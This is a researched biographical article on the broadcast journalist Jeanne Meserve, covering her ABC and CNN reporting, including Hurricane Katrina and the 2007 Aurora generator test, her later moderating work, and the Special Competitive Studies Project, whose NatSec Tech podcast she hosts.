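# Jeanne Meserve: from ABC and CNN correspondent to host of the NatSec Tech podcast

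## Reporting for ABC News and anchoring at CNN, to 2001

Jeanne Meserve is an American broadcast journalist who reported for ABC News and then spent most of two decades at CNN. Since January 2023 she has hosted *NatSec Tech*, an interview podcast on technology and national security. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US organisation that works on AI, emerging technology and national competitiveness, produces the podcast.

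Jeanne Meserve took her degree in 1974, started in radio, and worked for a television station in Richmond, Virginia, in the 1980s. She then reported for ABC, which dismissed her around the winter of 1991–92. CNN hired her within the next four years. She created the channel's homeland security beat after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and left in 2011 for a university fellowship and work as a moderator. A 2023 speaker biography from the Austin festival SXSW, *Jeanne Meserve*, listed a second job alongside the podcast, as a security expert for Canada's CTV News.

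Much of the published information about Meserve's career before 2001 comes from short biographies of this kind. Conferences often print a paragraph supplied by the speaker, so biographies that agree may all come from Meserve herself. Press coverage from the 1990s provides an independent check on a few points, the most useful of which concerns the worst moment of her career.

### Anchor, correspondent and beat

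An anchor presents a news programme from the studio and leads live coverage of major events, while a correspondent reports from the field or from one institution. On 25 May 1988, for example, according to the Vanderbilt Television News Archive's *USSR / Afghanistan* (1988), Peter Jennings introduced a story from ABC's studio and Walter Rodgers reported it from Moscow, where a defence ministry spokesman had read out the numbers of Soviet dead, wounded and missing in Afghanistan. Jennings needed to know enough to introduce the story, while Rodgers needed the spokesman's statement, a translation and some idea of what the figures meant.

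Meserve worked as both a reporter and an anchor, starting in local television, where she did both jobs at once. People move between the two jobs in both directions. Catherine Crier, a former Texas judge who became a CNN anchor in 1989, left in late 1992 for ABC's magazine programme *20/20* because she wanted to "get into the field as a correspondent", she said in the Los Angeles Times' *TELEVISION* (1992).

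A beat is a subject or institution that one reporter covers continuously. In the early 1990s, the *American Journalism Review* listed new appointments at National Public Radio, including Brian Naylor to Capitol Hill, Joe Palca to science and Derek Reveron to Miami. Naylor and Palca had beats in this sense, whereas a correspondent in Miami covers whatever happens there. A reporter on a beat learns the officials, the paperwork and the history, and can tell when something is new, but usually comes to depend on those same officials for the next story.

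### From a polka station to the State Department

Meserve studied English literature at Middlebury College in Vermont and graduated in 1974. The college later gave her its Alumni Achievement Award, according to Middlebury College's *Jeanne Meserve*. Her career began at a radio station that played polkas, by her own account in *From CBS6 to CNN and beyond*, an interview on the website TVJerry.

Meserve next worked as an anchor and reporter at CBS6, the CBS station in Richmond. The interviewer, who was a reviewer at the station during those years, also places her there in the 1980s. He and Meserve talked about the change of culture for a New Englander in Virginia, her first barbecue, and how her husband, who has directed NBC's Sunday interview programme *Meet the Press*, had helped her career.

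According to the Copenhagen Democracy Summit's *Jeanne Meserve*, a biography for a 2025 conference that she hosted, Meserve covered the White House and the State Department for ABC and reported from the Middle East, Asia and Europe. Middlebury College's biography lists China instead of Asia and says she did the foreign reporting as part of the State Department job. This is plausible, since State Department reporters travel with the secretary of state, and the regions listed could easily be destinations on those trips. Neither biography gives a year for either assignment or names a single report that she made for ABC.

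One sentence in an AJR feature about the networks' Washington bureaus, apparently from late 1992, comes closest to confirming her account independently. It lists Meserve, Sander Vanocur and Steve Shepard among departed ABC staff who together had covered the White House, the Pentagon and the State Department, but it does not specify who had which beat.

### Dismissal by ABC

That feature was about people leaving. In June 1991, the Los Angeles Times' *ENTERTAINMENT* (1991) reported that sources at Capital Cities/ABC, the network's parent company, expected about 200 layoffs, mostly at ABC. ABC News was also reviewing its newsgathering costs and might close bureaus as a result. CBS and NBC had just announced bureau cutbacks.

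Some months later, ABC dismissed Meserve and Shepard in Washington, and a reporter and a producer in Denver, "in budget cuts". Rowe (1992) reported the dismissals that April in *Bylines*, the trade magazine's column of job changes. Another item in the column concerns a letter of 13 January, so the dismissals probably happened that winter.

AJR reported that ABC News was the only network news division to show a profit, thanks to programmes such as *20/20* and *Nightline*. But its Washington bureau was twice the size of either rival's. Roone Arledge, the president of ABC News, had built up the staff by hiring people away from other networks in the bidding wars of the late 1970s and early 1980s, and Capital Cities now sent in its own people to watch the spending. Seven correspondents and three off-air reporters (who gather news without appearing on screen) left the bureau within a year.

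The networks were retreating from Washington partly to save money and partly because some executives thought the city deserved less airtime. *N.Y. Responds* (Negin, 1992) includes a reply to the magazine's criticism from Steve Friedman, executive producer of NBC's *Nightly News*, who said it was no longer correct to cover Washington as a solver of problems. "We go where the news is, and that's not necessarily in Washington," Friedman said. With all three broadcast networks cutting back, it was therefore a bad time for a correspondent with White House and State Department experience to be looking for work.

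Meserve's own recollection fits this. In her 2011 farewell memo to colleagues, which Adweek published, she wrote, "Twenty years ago I thought my television career was over". She did not mention ABC or her dismissal there, but the dates roughly match if "twenty years" is a round number.

### Hiring by CNN

Next in the memo, Meserve thanked Bill Headline, CNN's Washington bureau chief, who she said "fought to give me a second chance". She did not say whom he had to fight or what the objection to her was.

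Headline certainly held the job at the time. *Bylines* (Revah, 1995) reported in December 1995 that he was stepping down after 12 years. Meserve was on the air at CNN when Rabin died that November, so CNN hired her between early 1992 and the autumn of 1995. The memo's "twenty years" suggests the early part of that range.

CNN was a plausible place for Meserve to go. In the same column as her dismissal, Rowe reported that CNN had hired producers with careers at ABC, CBS and PBS for a special-assignment unit, and had made the freelancer Jamie McIntyre a correspondent in Washington. CNN also had 24 hours to fill each day, so it had more use for someone who could both report and present than a network with a half-hour evening newscast did.

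### The Rabin assassination and the death of Diana

The Copenhagen Democracy Summit credits Meserve with anchoring CNN's worldwide coverage of the assassination of the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin and the death of Diana, Princess of Wales. She put these two first in the list of stories in her farewell memo. An anchor covering a sudden event live has no finished script. She relays reports as they arrive, questions correspondents and callers, and repeats the known facts for viewers who have just tuned in, and she has to avoid presenting unconfirmed reports as fact.

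Yigal Amir, an Israeli opponent of the peace process with the Palestinians, shot Rabin after a rally in Tel Aviv on Saturday 4 November 1995. The Los Angeles Times' *From Rabin’s Funeral, the Scene and the Unseen* reported that CNN was the only US network to give the assassination extended coverage that day. ABC, CBS and NBC caught up on Monday, when they flew their star anchors to Israel and covered the funeral live with pictures from Israeli television. CNN was therefore the obvious channel for Americans following the story for much of that weekend. If Meserve anchored most of its coverage, as her biographies imply, she had a larger share of the national audience for the event than her standing at the channel would suggest. Middlebury College says the coverage won awards but does not name them.

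More detail is available about the night of Diana's death, though not about Meserve's hours that night. The crash in Paris happened early on Saturday evening, New York time, during Labor Day weekend, when newsrooms had few people in. ABC, CNN and NBC all got word of her death at 11:50 p.m., more than five hours after the crash, and CBS lagged behind, according to The Seattle Times' *CNN Had To Fend Off Hoax As Networks Jumped To Cover Diana's* (1997). Until then, anchors covering the story were reporting a serious accident without knowing whether she would live. CNN and ABC spent the most time on the story in the first few hours.

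CNN also appears to have put a hoaxer on the air. A man who said he had witnessed the crash told the channel that he had seen Diana's companion, Dodi Fayed, injured, and that it had upset him. When the anchor Linden Soles asked how he felt, the caller began to yell. The questions were reasonable, and an anchor can't verify a caller's identity during a live call. It is the producers' job to do that before they put the call through.

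Coverage on this scale passes from one anchor to another, as Soles's part in the broadcast shows. "Anchored" in a biography can therefore mean the first hour, the longest stretch or one shift among several. For both Rabin and Diana, the claim that Meserve anchored comes from biographies probably based on her own account. Her farewell memo lists both stories but does not describe her work on either.

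### The 1996 and 2000 elections

Her role in CNN's election coverage is even less clear. Copenhagen Democracy Summit calls her "a key member of the CNN political team" in 1996 and 2000 but doesn't describe her work. She was probably not the lead anchor. CNN had hired Judy Woodruff from PBS in April 1993 to present the daily programme *Inside Politics* with Bernard Shaw and to co-anchor special events such as the party conventions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *TELEVISION* (1993). Meserve might have reported from the campaigns, filled in for the anchors, or both.

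It was a good time to cover politics for a cable channel. The broadcast networks had stopped carrying the conventions from the opening gavel to the closing one, and their veterans were gloomy about it. In the Los Angeles Times (2000), Dan Rather of CBS, who had been going to conventions since 1956, compared convention reporters to blacksmiths: "There's very little call for people who can shoe horses anymore." CNN, MSNBC, Fox News, C-SPAN and PBS still planned full coverage that summer. Meserve's knowledge of Washington and its institutions, which ABC had paid for and then decided it could do without, stayed useful longer at CNN.

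### Elián González, the Murrow Award and the Emmys

Her reporting from Cuba is the only work from these years for which her biographies name an award. In November 1999 a boat carrying Elián González and his mother from Cuba to the United States sank. His mother and all but two of the other passengers drowned, according to ADST, an organisation that collects the oral histories of American diplomats. The boy went to live with relatives in Miami, who wanted to keep him, but his father, in Cuba, wanted him back.

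Seven months of legal argument followed, during a presidential campaign. Federal agents took the six-year-old from his relatives' house, and a court decided he was too young to apply for asylum. When the Supreme Court declined to review that decision, he went home with his father on 28 June 2000.

Most of the dispute over Elian Gonzalez took place in Florida and in the American courts. Meserve went to Cuba as a visiting correspondent. There, a correspondent could report on the father's family and on a government that had made the boy's return a national cause. CNN had a bureau in Havana, and its chief, Lucia Newman, reported on the boy's new life a year later for CNN's *Looking Back at Elian Gonzalez* (2001). Meserve's biographies do not describe her reports from Cuba or give their number.

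According to Middlebury College, her series from Havana won her an Edward R. Murrow Award. Both the association of American broadcast news directors and the Overseas Press Club give a Murrow award, and the college does not specify which she won. The series could have been eligible for either.

The two Emmys are the least clear item in her record. The Copenhagen Democracy Summit and SXSW both place them in her time at CNN and ABC, which would make them national news awards rather than local ones from Richmond. Both say she "earned" the Emmys but "contributed to" two Peabody Awards that went to CNN, which suggests the Emmys were hers by name. Neither gives a programme or a year, so the awards can't yet be tied to a particular broadcast. Middlebury's biography, which dates from after she left CNN, describes her other prizes in some detail but doesn't mention the Emmys, though short biographies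 often leave things out.

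## Covering terrorism, disasters and cyberattack at CNN, 2001 to 2011

### The homeland security beat

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government had no homeland security department for a reporter to cover. Customs inspectors worked for the Treasury, the Coast Guard for the Department of Transportation and immigration officers for the Justice Department. President George W. Bush set up a homeland security office in the White House within weeks of the attacks. Congress then merged 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which began work in 2003.

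The beat Meserve created at CNN developed alongside this reorganisation and occupied much of her last decade at the channel, which she left in 2011. It covered intelligence, aviation, borders, ports, bioterrorism and cyberattack. A terrorist might exploit a weakness in any of these areas, but they otherwise have little in common, and few resembled the diplomacy she had covered for ABC.

On 27 September 2007, CNN's morning programme led with Meserve's report on the electricity grid, followed by a story about congressional investigators who had carried mock radioactive material across the Canadian border at several places with little or no trouble. CNN's *Threat To America; Kolkraft Recall; Family-Friendly Skies; Chelsea Photo Flap* (2007) reported that the Border Patrol had nearly 12,000 agents on the southern border and fewer than 1,000 on the northern one. Both stories covered weaknesses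 that attackers could exploit, rather than actual attacks. Such stories are hard to check because the officials who know most about a weakness may have reasons to understate or exaggerate it.

Meserve also covered crimes as they happened. She reported on the snipers who killed ten people around Washington in October 2002, the kidnapping of the Utah teenager Elizabeth Smart and the 2007 shootings at Virginia Tech. Her beat also included hurricanes because DHS had absorbed FEMA, the federal disaster agency.

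### Hurricane Katrina: from the Superdome to the overpass

Meserve flew into New Orleans with the producer Jim Spellman on Saturday 27 August 2005, two days before the storm, and covered the evacuation. She later described what followed in an interview with Adweek.

In mid-afternoon on Monday, a CNN producer at the Superdome, the stadium where the city was sheltering people who had not left, called to ask for a crew. Meserve arrived to see Oliver Thomas, the president of the City Council, bringing in elderly people who were soaking wet. When she asked him what was going on, he said, "My city is dying." She told him to show her, and he took the crew to Interstate 10, where two boats were landing survivors on an overpass above the Eighth Ward. A little further along, the highway was under water.

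The city's daily newspaper supports several points in her account. According to its reports of 30 August, reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *The Times-Picayune, by Staff* (2006), National Guard trucks began taking people from flooded houses to the Superdome at 3:30 p.m. Thomas teared up as he talked about the Ninth Ward, where he had grown up. Along one stretch of the interstate, only housetops showed above the water, and people waiting for rescue shone lights or called out to the few passing drivers.

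At about 6 p.m., Meserve phoned *The Situation Room*, CNN's afternoon news programme, and told viewers that New Orleans had not narrowly escaped disaster, as some television reports were suggesting. The evidence for this call is her own account.

Mark Biello, a CNN cameraman, went out in one of the boats while Meserve stayed on the interstate and talked to survivors. After dark the rescuers had to stop because live power lines and leaking gas made the water too dangerous. Meserve could no longer see anyone, but she could hear people screaming. Biello was gone for hours, and she thought he might be dead.

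### The call to Aaron Brown

When Biello returned, the crew drove back to its hotel and Meserve reached CNN in Atlanta by landline. Aaron Brown put her on the air in the hour that began at 11 p.m. Eastern time (10 p.m. in New Orleans), according to CNN's *Aftermath of Hurricane Katrina* (2005). She remembered getting through a few minutes before the programme ended, but Brown conducted two more long telephone interviews after hers.

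Speaking without a script, she began, "It's been horrible," and described people yelling for help and dogs yelping in the dark. She had watched rescuers bring in a woman with a severed leg. One boat had left a large group of people on railway tracks, the only land above water, where they waited for what seemed to her a couple of hours. When another boat got them to the highway, there was no truck, and they set off into the city on foot. A fire captain who had taken out his own boat told her that he had rescued 75 people from about ten blocks and that he doubted the boats had reached everyone.

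When Brown asked about the neighbourhood, Meserve said it was poor, with mostly one-storey houses. She guessed that some residents had no car and some could not have afforded a hotel room. She added that the residents had heard many warnings, that there was shelter downtown, and that the rescuers said everyone they picked up regretted staying.

Survivors told the newspaper's reporters much the same that day. Some had lacked the money or a car to leave. Others had not believed the storm could be as bad as forecast, or said relatives had left without them. So her guess was right for some residents, and she had told viewers it was a guess.

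She was just as open about what she didn't know. She said that nobody had any idea how many people the flood had stranded, and that she had seen no aerial pictures. She thought she had been about five miles east of the city centre, at one end of the Ninth Ward, though in the later interview she said the Eighth. Biello, who followed her on the programme, placed the flooded houses "not too far from the dome".

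Above all, Meserve did not know why the water was rising. She had noticed that it was about six inches deeper downtown than when she had left that afternoon. She and Brown wondered whether the tide was responsible, and Brown later asked his control room, on air, to look into it. The cause was almost certainly a levee failure that Meserve did not know about. A large section of the 17th Street Canal levee had given way late that morning, and water from Lake Pontchartrain was pouring through the gap into the city.

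### Whether she was first

The claim that Meserve was the first to report the flooding of New Orleans is too strong. Local officials reported flooding from about 8 a.m. on 29 August, and by 9 a.m. the east of the city was several feet under water, according to *Katrina*, a timeline by the Annenberg Public Policy Center's fact-checking project. That day the local paper's reporters followed a locksmith's private rescue boat through the Ninth Ward and St Bernard Parish, and their colleagues reported the canal levee breach, which Meserve did not report. Brown had also opened the hour by saying that most of the city was under water and that hundreds of people were on rooftops, although some of that may have come from Meserve's earlier call.

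Meserve made a more modest claim to Adweek, saying that it appeared to be the first time many people had heard and understood what was happening. This is plausible because the newspaper's printed accounts are dated the following day, much of the city had no power, and CNN had a national audience that night.

She also wished that more people in the federal government's operations centres had been listening, because they could have used the information. According to the Annenberg timeline, state and federal officials took a full day to realise what the canal breach was doing to the city. On Tuesday afternoon Senator David Vitter told a press conference that New Orleans was not "filling up like a bowl", and none of the officials beside him corrected him.

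### The tears and the awards

After describing the flood to Brown for several minutes, Meserve began to sob. She had not expected to, and later said she was "not altogether happy" about it. At the time she wasn't sure it was professional, though she came to think it might have got the point across. Brown told viewers that nobody who had heard her voice could think of reporters as thrill seekers. She replied that they sometimes were, but that standing in the dark and hearing people no one could reach was different.

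Brown said the next day that he had received more than 600 emails praising the report. David Carr, the media columnist of *The New York Times*, called it prescient. It was also careful reporting, tears or no tears. For almost everything she said, Meserve made clear whether she had seen it, heard it from someone else or guessed it. (Brown also mentioned that she had been at CNN for almost 15 years, he thought, which supports the idea that CNN hired her soon after ABC dismissed her.)

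CNN won a Peabody Award, one of the main American prizes for broadcasting, for its coverage of Katrina. Meserve's biographies say she contributed to two Peabodys, and this is presumably one of them. The prize went to the whole channel, which had dozens of people on the Gulf Coast that night. Meserve's reporting also earned her an honor named after David Bloom, an NBC correspondent who died in 2003 while covering the invasion of Iraq.

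### The Aurora story

Meserve's report of 27 September 2007 began with a video of an electricity generator shaking, smoking and stopping. Government researchers at the Idaho National Laboratory had destroyed it that March in an experiment called Aurora. They had hacked into a replica of a power plant's control system and made the generator run out of control. CNN agreed to a DHS request not to divulge certain technical details, and Meserve explained the method only in general terms.

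The physical damage was newsworthy because, according to Joe Weiss, a control systems expert whom Meserve interviewed, people had assumed that hackers could at worst shut things down. A power company can restart a plant that hackers have switched off, but it has to repair or replace a generator they have destroyed. Some experts feared that a coordinated attack could do damage that would take months to fix.

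In CNN's *Mouse click could plunge city into darkness, experts say* (2007), Meserve reported the economist Scott Borg's projection that a three-month power outage across a third of the country would cost $700 billion. On television, Borg compared this to 40 to 50 large hurricanes striking at once. His estimate covered the cost of such a blackout, not its likelihood or whether an attack like the one in Idaho could cause it. Meserve raised that possibility as a question and called it a "nightmare scenario", but viewers heard Borg's comparison moments after watching smoke pour from a generator.

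Meserve asked Robert Jamison, an acting undersecretary at DHS, "Can you say right now that this vulnerability has been eliminated?" He said he couldn't, but that "a lot of risk has been taken off the table".

In the online article, Jamison also said that an attacker would first need access to a particular control system, which would have to be vulnerable to this kind of attack and lack basic security measures. The attacker would also have to understand the equipment. Jamison said there was no indication that anybody was trying to exploit the weakness. Borg said that perhaps only banking and telecommunications had better cybersecurity than electric power.

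The taped television report left out most of this, but after the 8 a.m. showing Meserve added live that there was no publicly known case of anyone hacking a power company's control system, and that DHS knew of no specific threat. Viewers who saw only the report still got a more frightening version than readers of the article. The anchors made it more frightening by introducing the report with talk of "a terrorist with a keyboard anywhere in the world".

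### How CNN got the video

Accounts conflict on how the video reached CNN and on whether it was secret. In her article, Meserve called it "previously classified" and said that CNN had obtained it. The anchor John Roberts also said "obtained", but about half an hour later his co-anchor, Kiran Chetry, told viewers that DHS was "releasing this video", according to CNN's *Threat to America* (2007).

The Associated Press obtained a copy of the video too, on 26 September, marked "Official Use Only", according to *US Video Shows Hacker Hit on Power Grid* (Bridis and Sullivan, 2007). The US government uses that marking for material that is sensitive but not classified. The security newsletter SANS (2007) wrote that CNN and the AP had "obtained and disclosed" the video. *Cyber Attack!* (2008), in the trade magazine Public Utilities Fortnightly, described it as a leak.

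In *Staged Attack Causes Generator to Self-Destruct*, the security writer Bruce Schneier published an opposite account, an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have advised DHS on fixing the problem. The sender said DHS had kept everything secret until it produced "a video and press release for CNN", but was angry with DHS and gave no evidence.

DHS accidentally released more material in 2014. A member of the public had asked for files on Operation Aurora, a series of foreign cyberattacks that shared the generator test's name. According to Waltman's *Aurora*, DHS instead sent a video clip and 840 pages about the test. Dale Peterson, a specialist in control systems, read the pages and noticed that the department's weekly reports called the test "Pandora" until mid-March 2007 and then stopped mentioning it. Peterson (2014) inferred that DHS had classified and renamed the project. He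 also wrote that people lost their jobs because the video got out.

Most of this would make sense if somebody leaked the video to reporters and DHS, once it knew the story was coming, provided Jamison for an interview and negotiated over the details. Chetry may have mistaken that cooperation for a release of the video. The project may well have been classified at some point, but the marking on the AP's copy suggests that the video was not, at least by the time reporters had it.

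### The dispute over the danger

The electricity industry objected at once. Stan Johnson, a manager at the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees the grid, told Bridis and Sullivan that the video was "not a realistic representation of how the power system would operate". Schneier thought people were exaggerating the risk to control systems, though he expected the risk to grow. He called the headline on CNN's article "definitely hype". His anonymous correspondent dismissed the vulnerability as bogus but conceded that the test had destroyed the machine's power unit and drive shaft.

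Congress was more worried. Three weeks after the broadcast, James Langevin, who chaired a House subcommittee on cybersecurity, cited CNN's report at a hearing (House Committee on Homeland Security, *To Secure the Electric Grid*, 2009) and called the problem serious, despite what the industry said. Michael McCaul, the subcommittee's senior Republican, called Aurora a good-news story because the government had found the weakness before an enemy did.

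At the same hearing, a DHS official could not say what share of electricity companies had made the recommended fixes. Tim Roxey, who led the private sector's response, reported that nearly all the nuclear plants had. He also complained of "mixed messages", with some people saying the flaw was too hard to exploit to matter much and others saying it was significant.

The papers released in 2014 suggest that DHS had been more worried than it let on. Computerworld's *New docs show DHS was more worried about critical infrastructure flaw* (2014) reports that DHS had spent about $2.8 million on the test and considered the flaw significant for refineries, pipelines and water systems as well as electric utilities. Yet little had changed in seven years. Peterson told the magazine that Aurora was either "an expensive demo with hyped results" or a serious weakness that nobody had fixed.

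Weiss has argued for years that it was the second. In a column for an industry website, he wrote that industry experts had planned the test, installed the generator as it would be in the real world and checked the results. He added that very few utilities had done anything about it. He still called for quick action in Control Global's *Not all cyberattacks are malware incidents* (2020). His business is control-system security, so he has a stake in the subject, but he also knows it much better than most people who dismissed it.

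Energy Central's *Do we still need to worry about a big cyberattack*, written 18 years after the test, argues that a purely remote attack of this kind would probably have failed in real conditions and would be even less likely to work today. It adds that the grid has enough spare capacity that losing one generator, even a very large one, would cause at most a local outage of a couple of hours. The machine in Idaho was a small diesel unit, although Meserve had introduced it as the kind "that power companies use to bring electricity to your home".

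The sceptics have a good case against inferring from one wrecked generator that a third of the country could lose power. But they have not disproved the central claim of Meserve's report, that hackers could physically destroy a generator. The Energy Central article even credits the publicity around the test with making the grid more secure, whereas Weiss told Computerworld that the industry, apart from two utilities, had done nothing.

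## Work after CNN and the move to the Special Competitive Studies Project

### The farewell memo

Meserve left CNN four years after the Aurora report. The New York Post broke the news of her departure, and Adweek published her memo to colleagues about it. The memo has no date, but it mentions Hurricane Irene, which hit the US East Coast in late August 2011. Middlebury College says she covered homeland security through the tenth anniversary of the September 11 attacks, so she probably sent the memo that September or soon afterwards.

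Meserve was still working out what to do next. She wrote that there were "a lot of moving parts" and that she could announce only one, a senior fellowship at George Washington University's Homeland Security Policy Institute, which would take up part of her time. She wanted to "help find solutions" to the problems she had covered since 11 September 2001. As a correspondent, she had described those problems and asked officials what they were doing about them. She evidently also wanted to make recommendations, which a fellow at a policy institute is free to do.

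In the memo, Meserve also named Carol Cratty and Mike Ahlers as her closest collaborators for years. Her biographies don't credit them, but much of the reporting on her beat was presumably joint work.

### The fellowship and the talk on risk

The fellowship lasted until 2017, according to Space Symposium 365's *Jeanne Meserve*, a biography on a space conference's website. By then the institute had become the Center for Cyber and Homeland Security. Her biographies mention no papers or proposals from those six years, so it is hard to tell how far she got in finding solutions.

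In 2011 Meserve also spoke at TEDxMiddlebury, a local offshoot of the TED talks held at her old college. The theme, "Embracing Risk", suited her ten years of reporting on weaknesses that might lead to attacks. Middlebury's page for the event describes her career but not what she argued in her talk.

### Television analysis and coaching

Her work for Canada's CTV News is harder to confirm. The SXSW biography called her a security expert for the channel, and A-Speakers, an agency that takes bookings for her, calls her CTV's international security analyst. Both texts are promotional, and neither gives a starting date or names a broadcast. The agency is also careless in calling her a "recipient of multiple Peabody Awards", since the prizes went to CNN.

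The CTV job is still plausible, because news channels often use former correspondents as analysts. It would also be worth tracing, because analysts give their own assessments, so recordings of these appearances would reveal more of Meserve's opinions than most of her other work since 2011.

Meserve coached clients from companies, educational institutions, non-profit organisations and government. Space Symposium 365 says her courses prepared them for media interviews, presentations, moderating, congressional testimony and crises. She could draw on her experience as an interviewer. When she asked Robert Jamison about the Aurora vulnerability, he made a brief admission and went straight to good news, which is roughly what media trainers teach. Her biographies do not name the clients, so it is unclear whether she later interviewed any of them.

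A-Speakers also offers talks by Meserve on women whose colleagues overlook their ideas, on ageism at work, and on communication in emergencies. The last, "Crisis in Crisis Communication", draws on her years as a homeland security correspondent, according to A-Speakers' summary. Its premise is that fake news has made people distrust traditional sources of information, and that in an emergency they may believe rumours on social media over a government agency. The summary gives fake news as the only cause, although Meserve had seen a different failure in New Orleans, where officials were slow to grasp what was happening.

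### Moderating

A moderator introduces the speakers, asks the questions and keeps everyone to time. An anchor does much of this too, but the event's organiser chooses the subject and the guests, and the audience often consists of people who work in the same field.

Meserve's first clients were policy organisations in or near Washington. Middlebury's 2011 page lists the Council on Foreign Relations, the Bipartisan Policy Center, the Intelligence and National Security Alliance and the Aspen Institute. The later list in Space Symposium 365 is more international and includes the Munich Security Conference, the Halifax International Security Forum, NATO's 70th anniversary and the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research. It also includes discussions of technology and trade for business groups and for The Atlantic's events division.

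She came closest to returning to political journalism in 2016, when she held town hall meetings with six Republican presidential contenders. Americans for Peace, Prosperity and Security, a group that wanted candidates to talk about national security, hosted the meetings. She had covered two presidential elections for CNN, but this time an organisation with an interest in the answers had arranged the questioning.

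She also sat on the board of the Space Foundation, a non-profit for which she moderated discussions. Her roles often overlapped in this way after she left CNN.

### The two security groups

In 2011 Meserve belonged to the Aspen Institute's Homeland Security Group. Later biographies list the Homeland Security Experts Group instead. According to that group's *About HSEG*, its members share information and ideas with the secretary of homeland security, government agencies and policymakers, and try to make the public more aware of new risks. The group also holds an annual forum for officials, companies and civil society.

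The group's co-chairs are Jane Harman, a former congresswoman, and Michael Chertoff, who ran DHS from 2005 to 2009, a period that included both Katrina and the Aurora test. Meserve had reported on his department's failures as a correspondent, and she now helps advise his successors as a member of the group. Joining the group was a natural way to pursue the aim in her memo, though membership would be awkward for a reporter still covering DHS.

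Chertoff also co-founded the Transatlantic Commission on Election Integrity in 2018 with Anders Fogh Rasmussen, the former Danish prime minister and NATO secretary general, to help democracies resist foreign interference in their elections. Meserve's biographies list her as a member of both bodies but don't describe her work in either. The best evidence that she took an active part in the commission is a testimonial for A-Speakers in which Rasmussen calls her "a collaborator in the battle against election interference."

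### The Copenhagen Democracy Summit

Rasmussen also says in his testimonial that Meserve has interviewed him and that she anchors his annual conference, the Copenhagen Democracy Summit. She was already its host and moderator in 2021, according to the summit's speaker list for that year, so this job came before the podcast.

The programme for the Copenhagen Democracy Summit of 13 and 14 May 2025 lists Meserve in 11 items over a day and a half. She opened and closed both days with Gordon Repinski, the other moderator. On the first morning she spent ten minutes with Nico Jaspers on the results of an international opinion survey about democracy, then was on stage with Rasmussen, the former British prime minister David Cameron and Rob Bauer, a Dutch admiral who had chaired NATO's military committee. Later that day she introduced two Ukrainian projects and moderated a discussion of America's role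 in the world, for which the programme listed Nancy Pelosi, Walter Russell Mead and Paul Lettow.

This takes a lot of preparation and the ability to change subject every half hour, which live television teaches. It leaves little time to press anyone for answers. On the second day, a session about Ukrainian culture and foreign policy began five minutes before the closing remarks.

Her session on AI was longer, starting at 10:00 that morning, 45 minutes before her next item. In "Leveraging AI for Conversations At Scale", she interviewed Beth Goldberg, a researcher at Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on threats to open societies. Conversations at scale are consultations in which thousands of people give their opinions and software sorts and summarises them, a job that would take human readers weeks. An interviewer could reasonably ask who checks the summaries and what happens to opinions that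 only a few people hold. The programme gives the title and the two names but not the questions, so it shows that Meserve discusses AI outside the podcast but not how she approaches it. The organisers or Goldberg may well have chosen the title, which presents the technology favourably.

### What SCSP is

By the time of that summit, Meserve had been hosting SCSP's podcast for more than two years. SCSP grew out of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created through the defence authorisation act for 2019 to make recommendations on AI and national security. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission. According to the commission, Mac Thornberry, a Texas Republican who had chaired the House Armed Services Committee, had nominated him.

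The commission finished its work in October 2021, after producing a 756-page report. In *As National AI Panel Shuts Down, New Think Tank Emerges*, Miller (2021) reported for Air & Space Forces Magazine that the commission's staff carried on with Schmidt's backing. The magazine filed the article under the Eric & Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, which suggests the money came through that fund.

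Schmidt announced the new organisation on 5 October 2021 and headed it himself, with the commission's executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, as chief executive. According to the launch announcement (Special Competitive Studies Project, 2021), the board consisted of Schmidt, Thornberry, the commission's vice chair Robert Work, and two former senior officials, Michèle Flournoy from the Obama administration and Nadia Schadlow from the Trump administration. The name and model came from the Special Studies Project, which Nelson Rockefeller launched in 1956 and Henry Kissinger led. That project brought prominent thinkers together to plan American strategy during the Cold War. Kissinger, then 98, endorsed the revival, and Bajraktari told a Senate forum on AI in 2023 that he and Schmidt had founded SCSP at Kissinger's urging (*Written Statement of Yll Bajraktari*).

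The Cold War model suits SCSP's view of the world. Its first report, from September 2022, described how China might dominate the technologies of the next decades. Saxena's *Our Geopolitical Future Rests in the Hands of Technology* summarised the argument. China would first control the supply chains for energy and emerging technologies. Countries that depended on Chinese equipment would then be unwilling to resist China's demands, and more governments would copy its political system. The US military would lose its technological edge, and China could cut off America's supply of microelectronics. The report treated 2025 to 2030 as the decisive period.

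SCSP's Bajraktari asked Congress for $32 billion for non-military AI research and for a public computing resource that would give researchers and students access to data and computing power. He also wanted a White House technology council chaired by the vice president. Saxena had complained that the 2022 report contained little about skilled immigration, and a year later Bajraktari called for more H-1B visas, which let American employers hire skilled foreigners.

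He took a middle position on regulation. He argued that existing agencies should regulate AI in their own sectors and concentrate on uses with large consequences for society, good or bad, while a central authority might fill the gaps later. He mentioned safety and democratic values several times, but his main argument was that America must keep its lead over China. His statement offered little support for the view that the race itself is the danger.

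SCSP is a non-profit organisation that draws its leaders from both parties, but this does not make it neutral about AI. Its founder and backer made his fortune in the technology industry, and by March 2026 SCSP was running a task force on AI and the future of work with Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips.

### How Meserve became the host

The first episode of *NatSec Tech* appeared on 4 January 2023. The Special Competitive Studies Project's page for the episode, *NatSec Tech Episode One*, names Meserve as the host, and its feed for the podcast, *NatSec Tech* (2026), calls her a "veteran award-winning journalist". Neither explains how she was chosen.

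There is no sign that Meserve worked for SCSP before, though she may have. The obvious occasion would have been its first Global Emerging Technology Summit in September 2022, which needed moderators for five panels. SCSP's *Global Emerging Technology Summit* describes the panels without naming any moderators, and Saxena, who attended, does not mention Meserve.

One connection between Meserve and SCSP is Rasmussen, who has worked closely with her. He and Flournoy, who later joined SCSP's board, discussed AI on stage at a conference of the national commission in Washington, according to WestExec Advisors, the consultancy that Flournoy co-founded. But people in this field often meet at conferences, and nothing suggests that Rasmussen recommended Meserve.

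SCSP probably chose Meserve because it needed an interviewer who understood national security and could explain it to people outside the field. By 2022 she had spent a decade doing this at the conferences its board members attend. At CNN she had also covered the technology of border security, nuclear detection and cyberattack. It is less clear whether she knew much about AI. A-Speakers lists it among the subjects of her events but gives no dates, so she may have gained that experience through the podcast.

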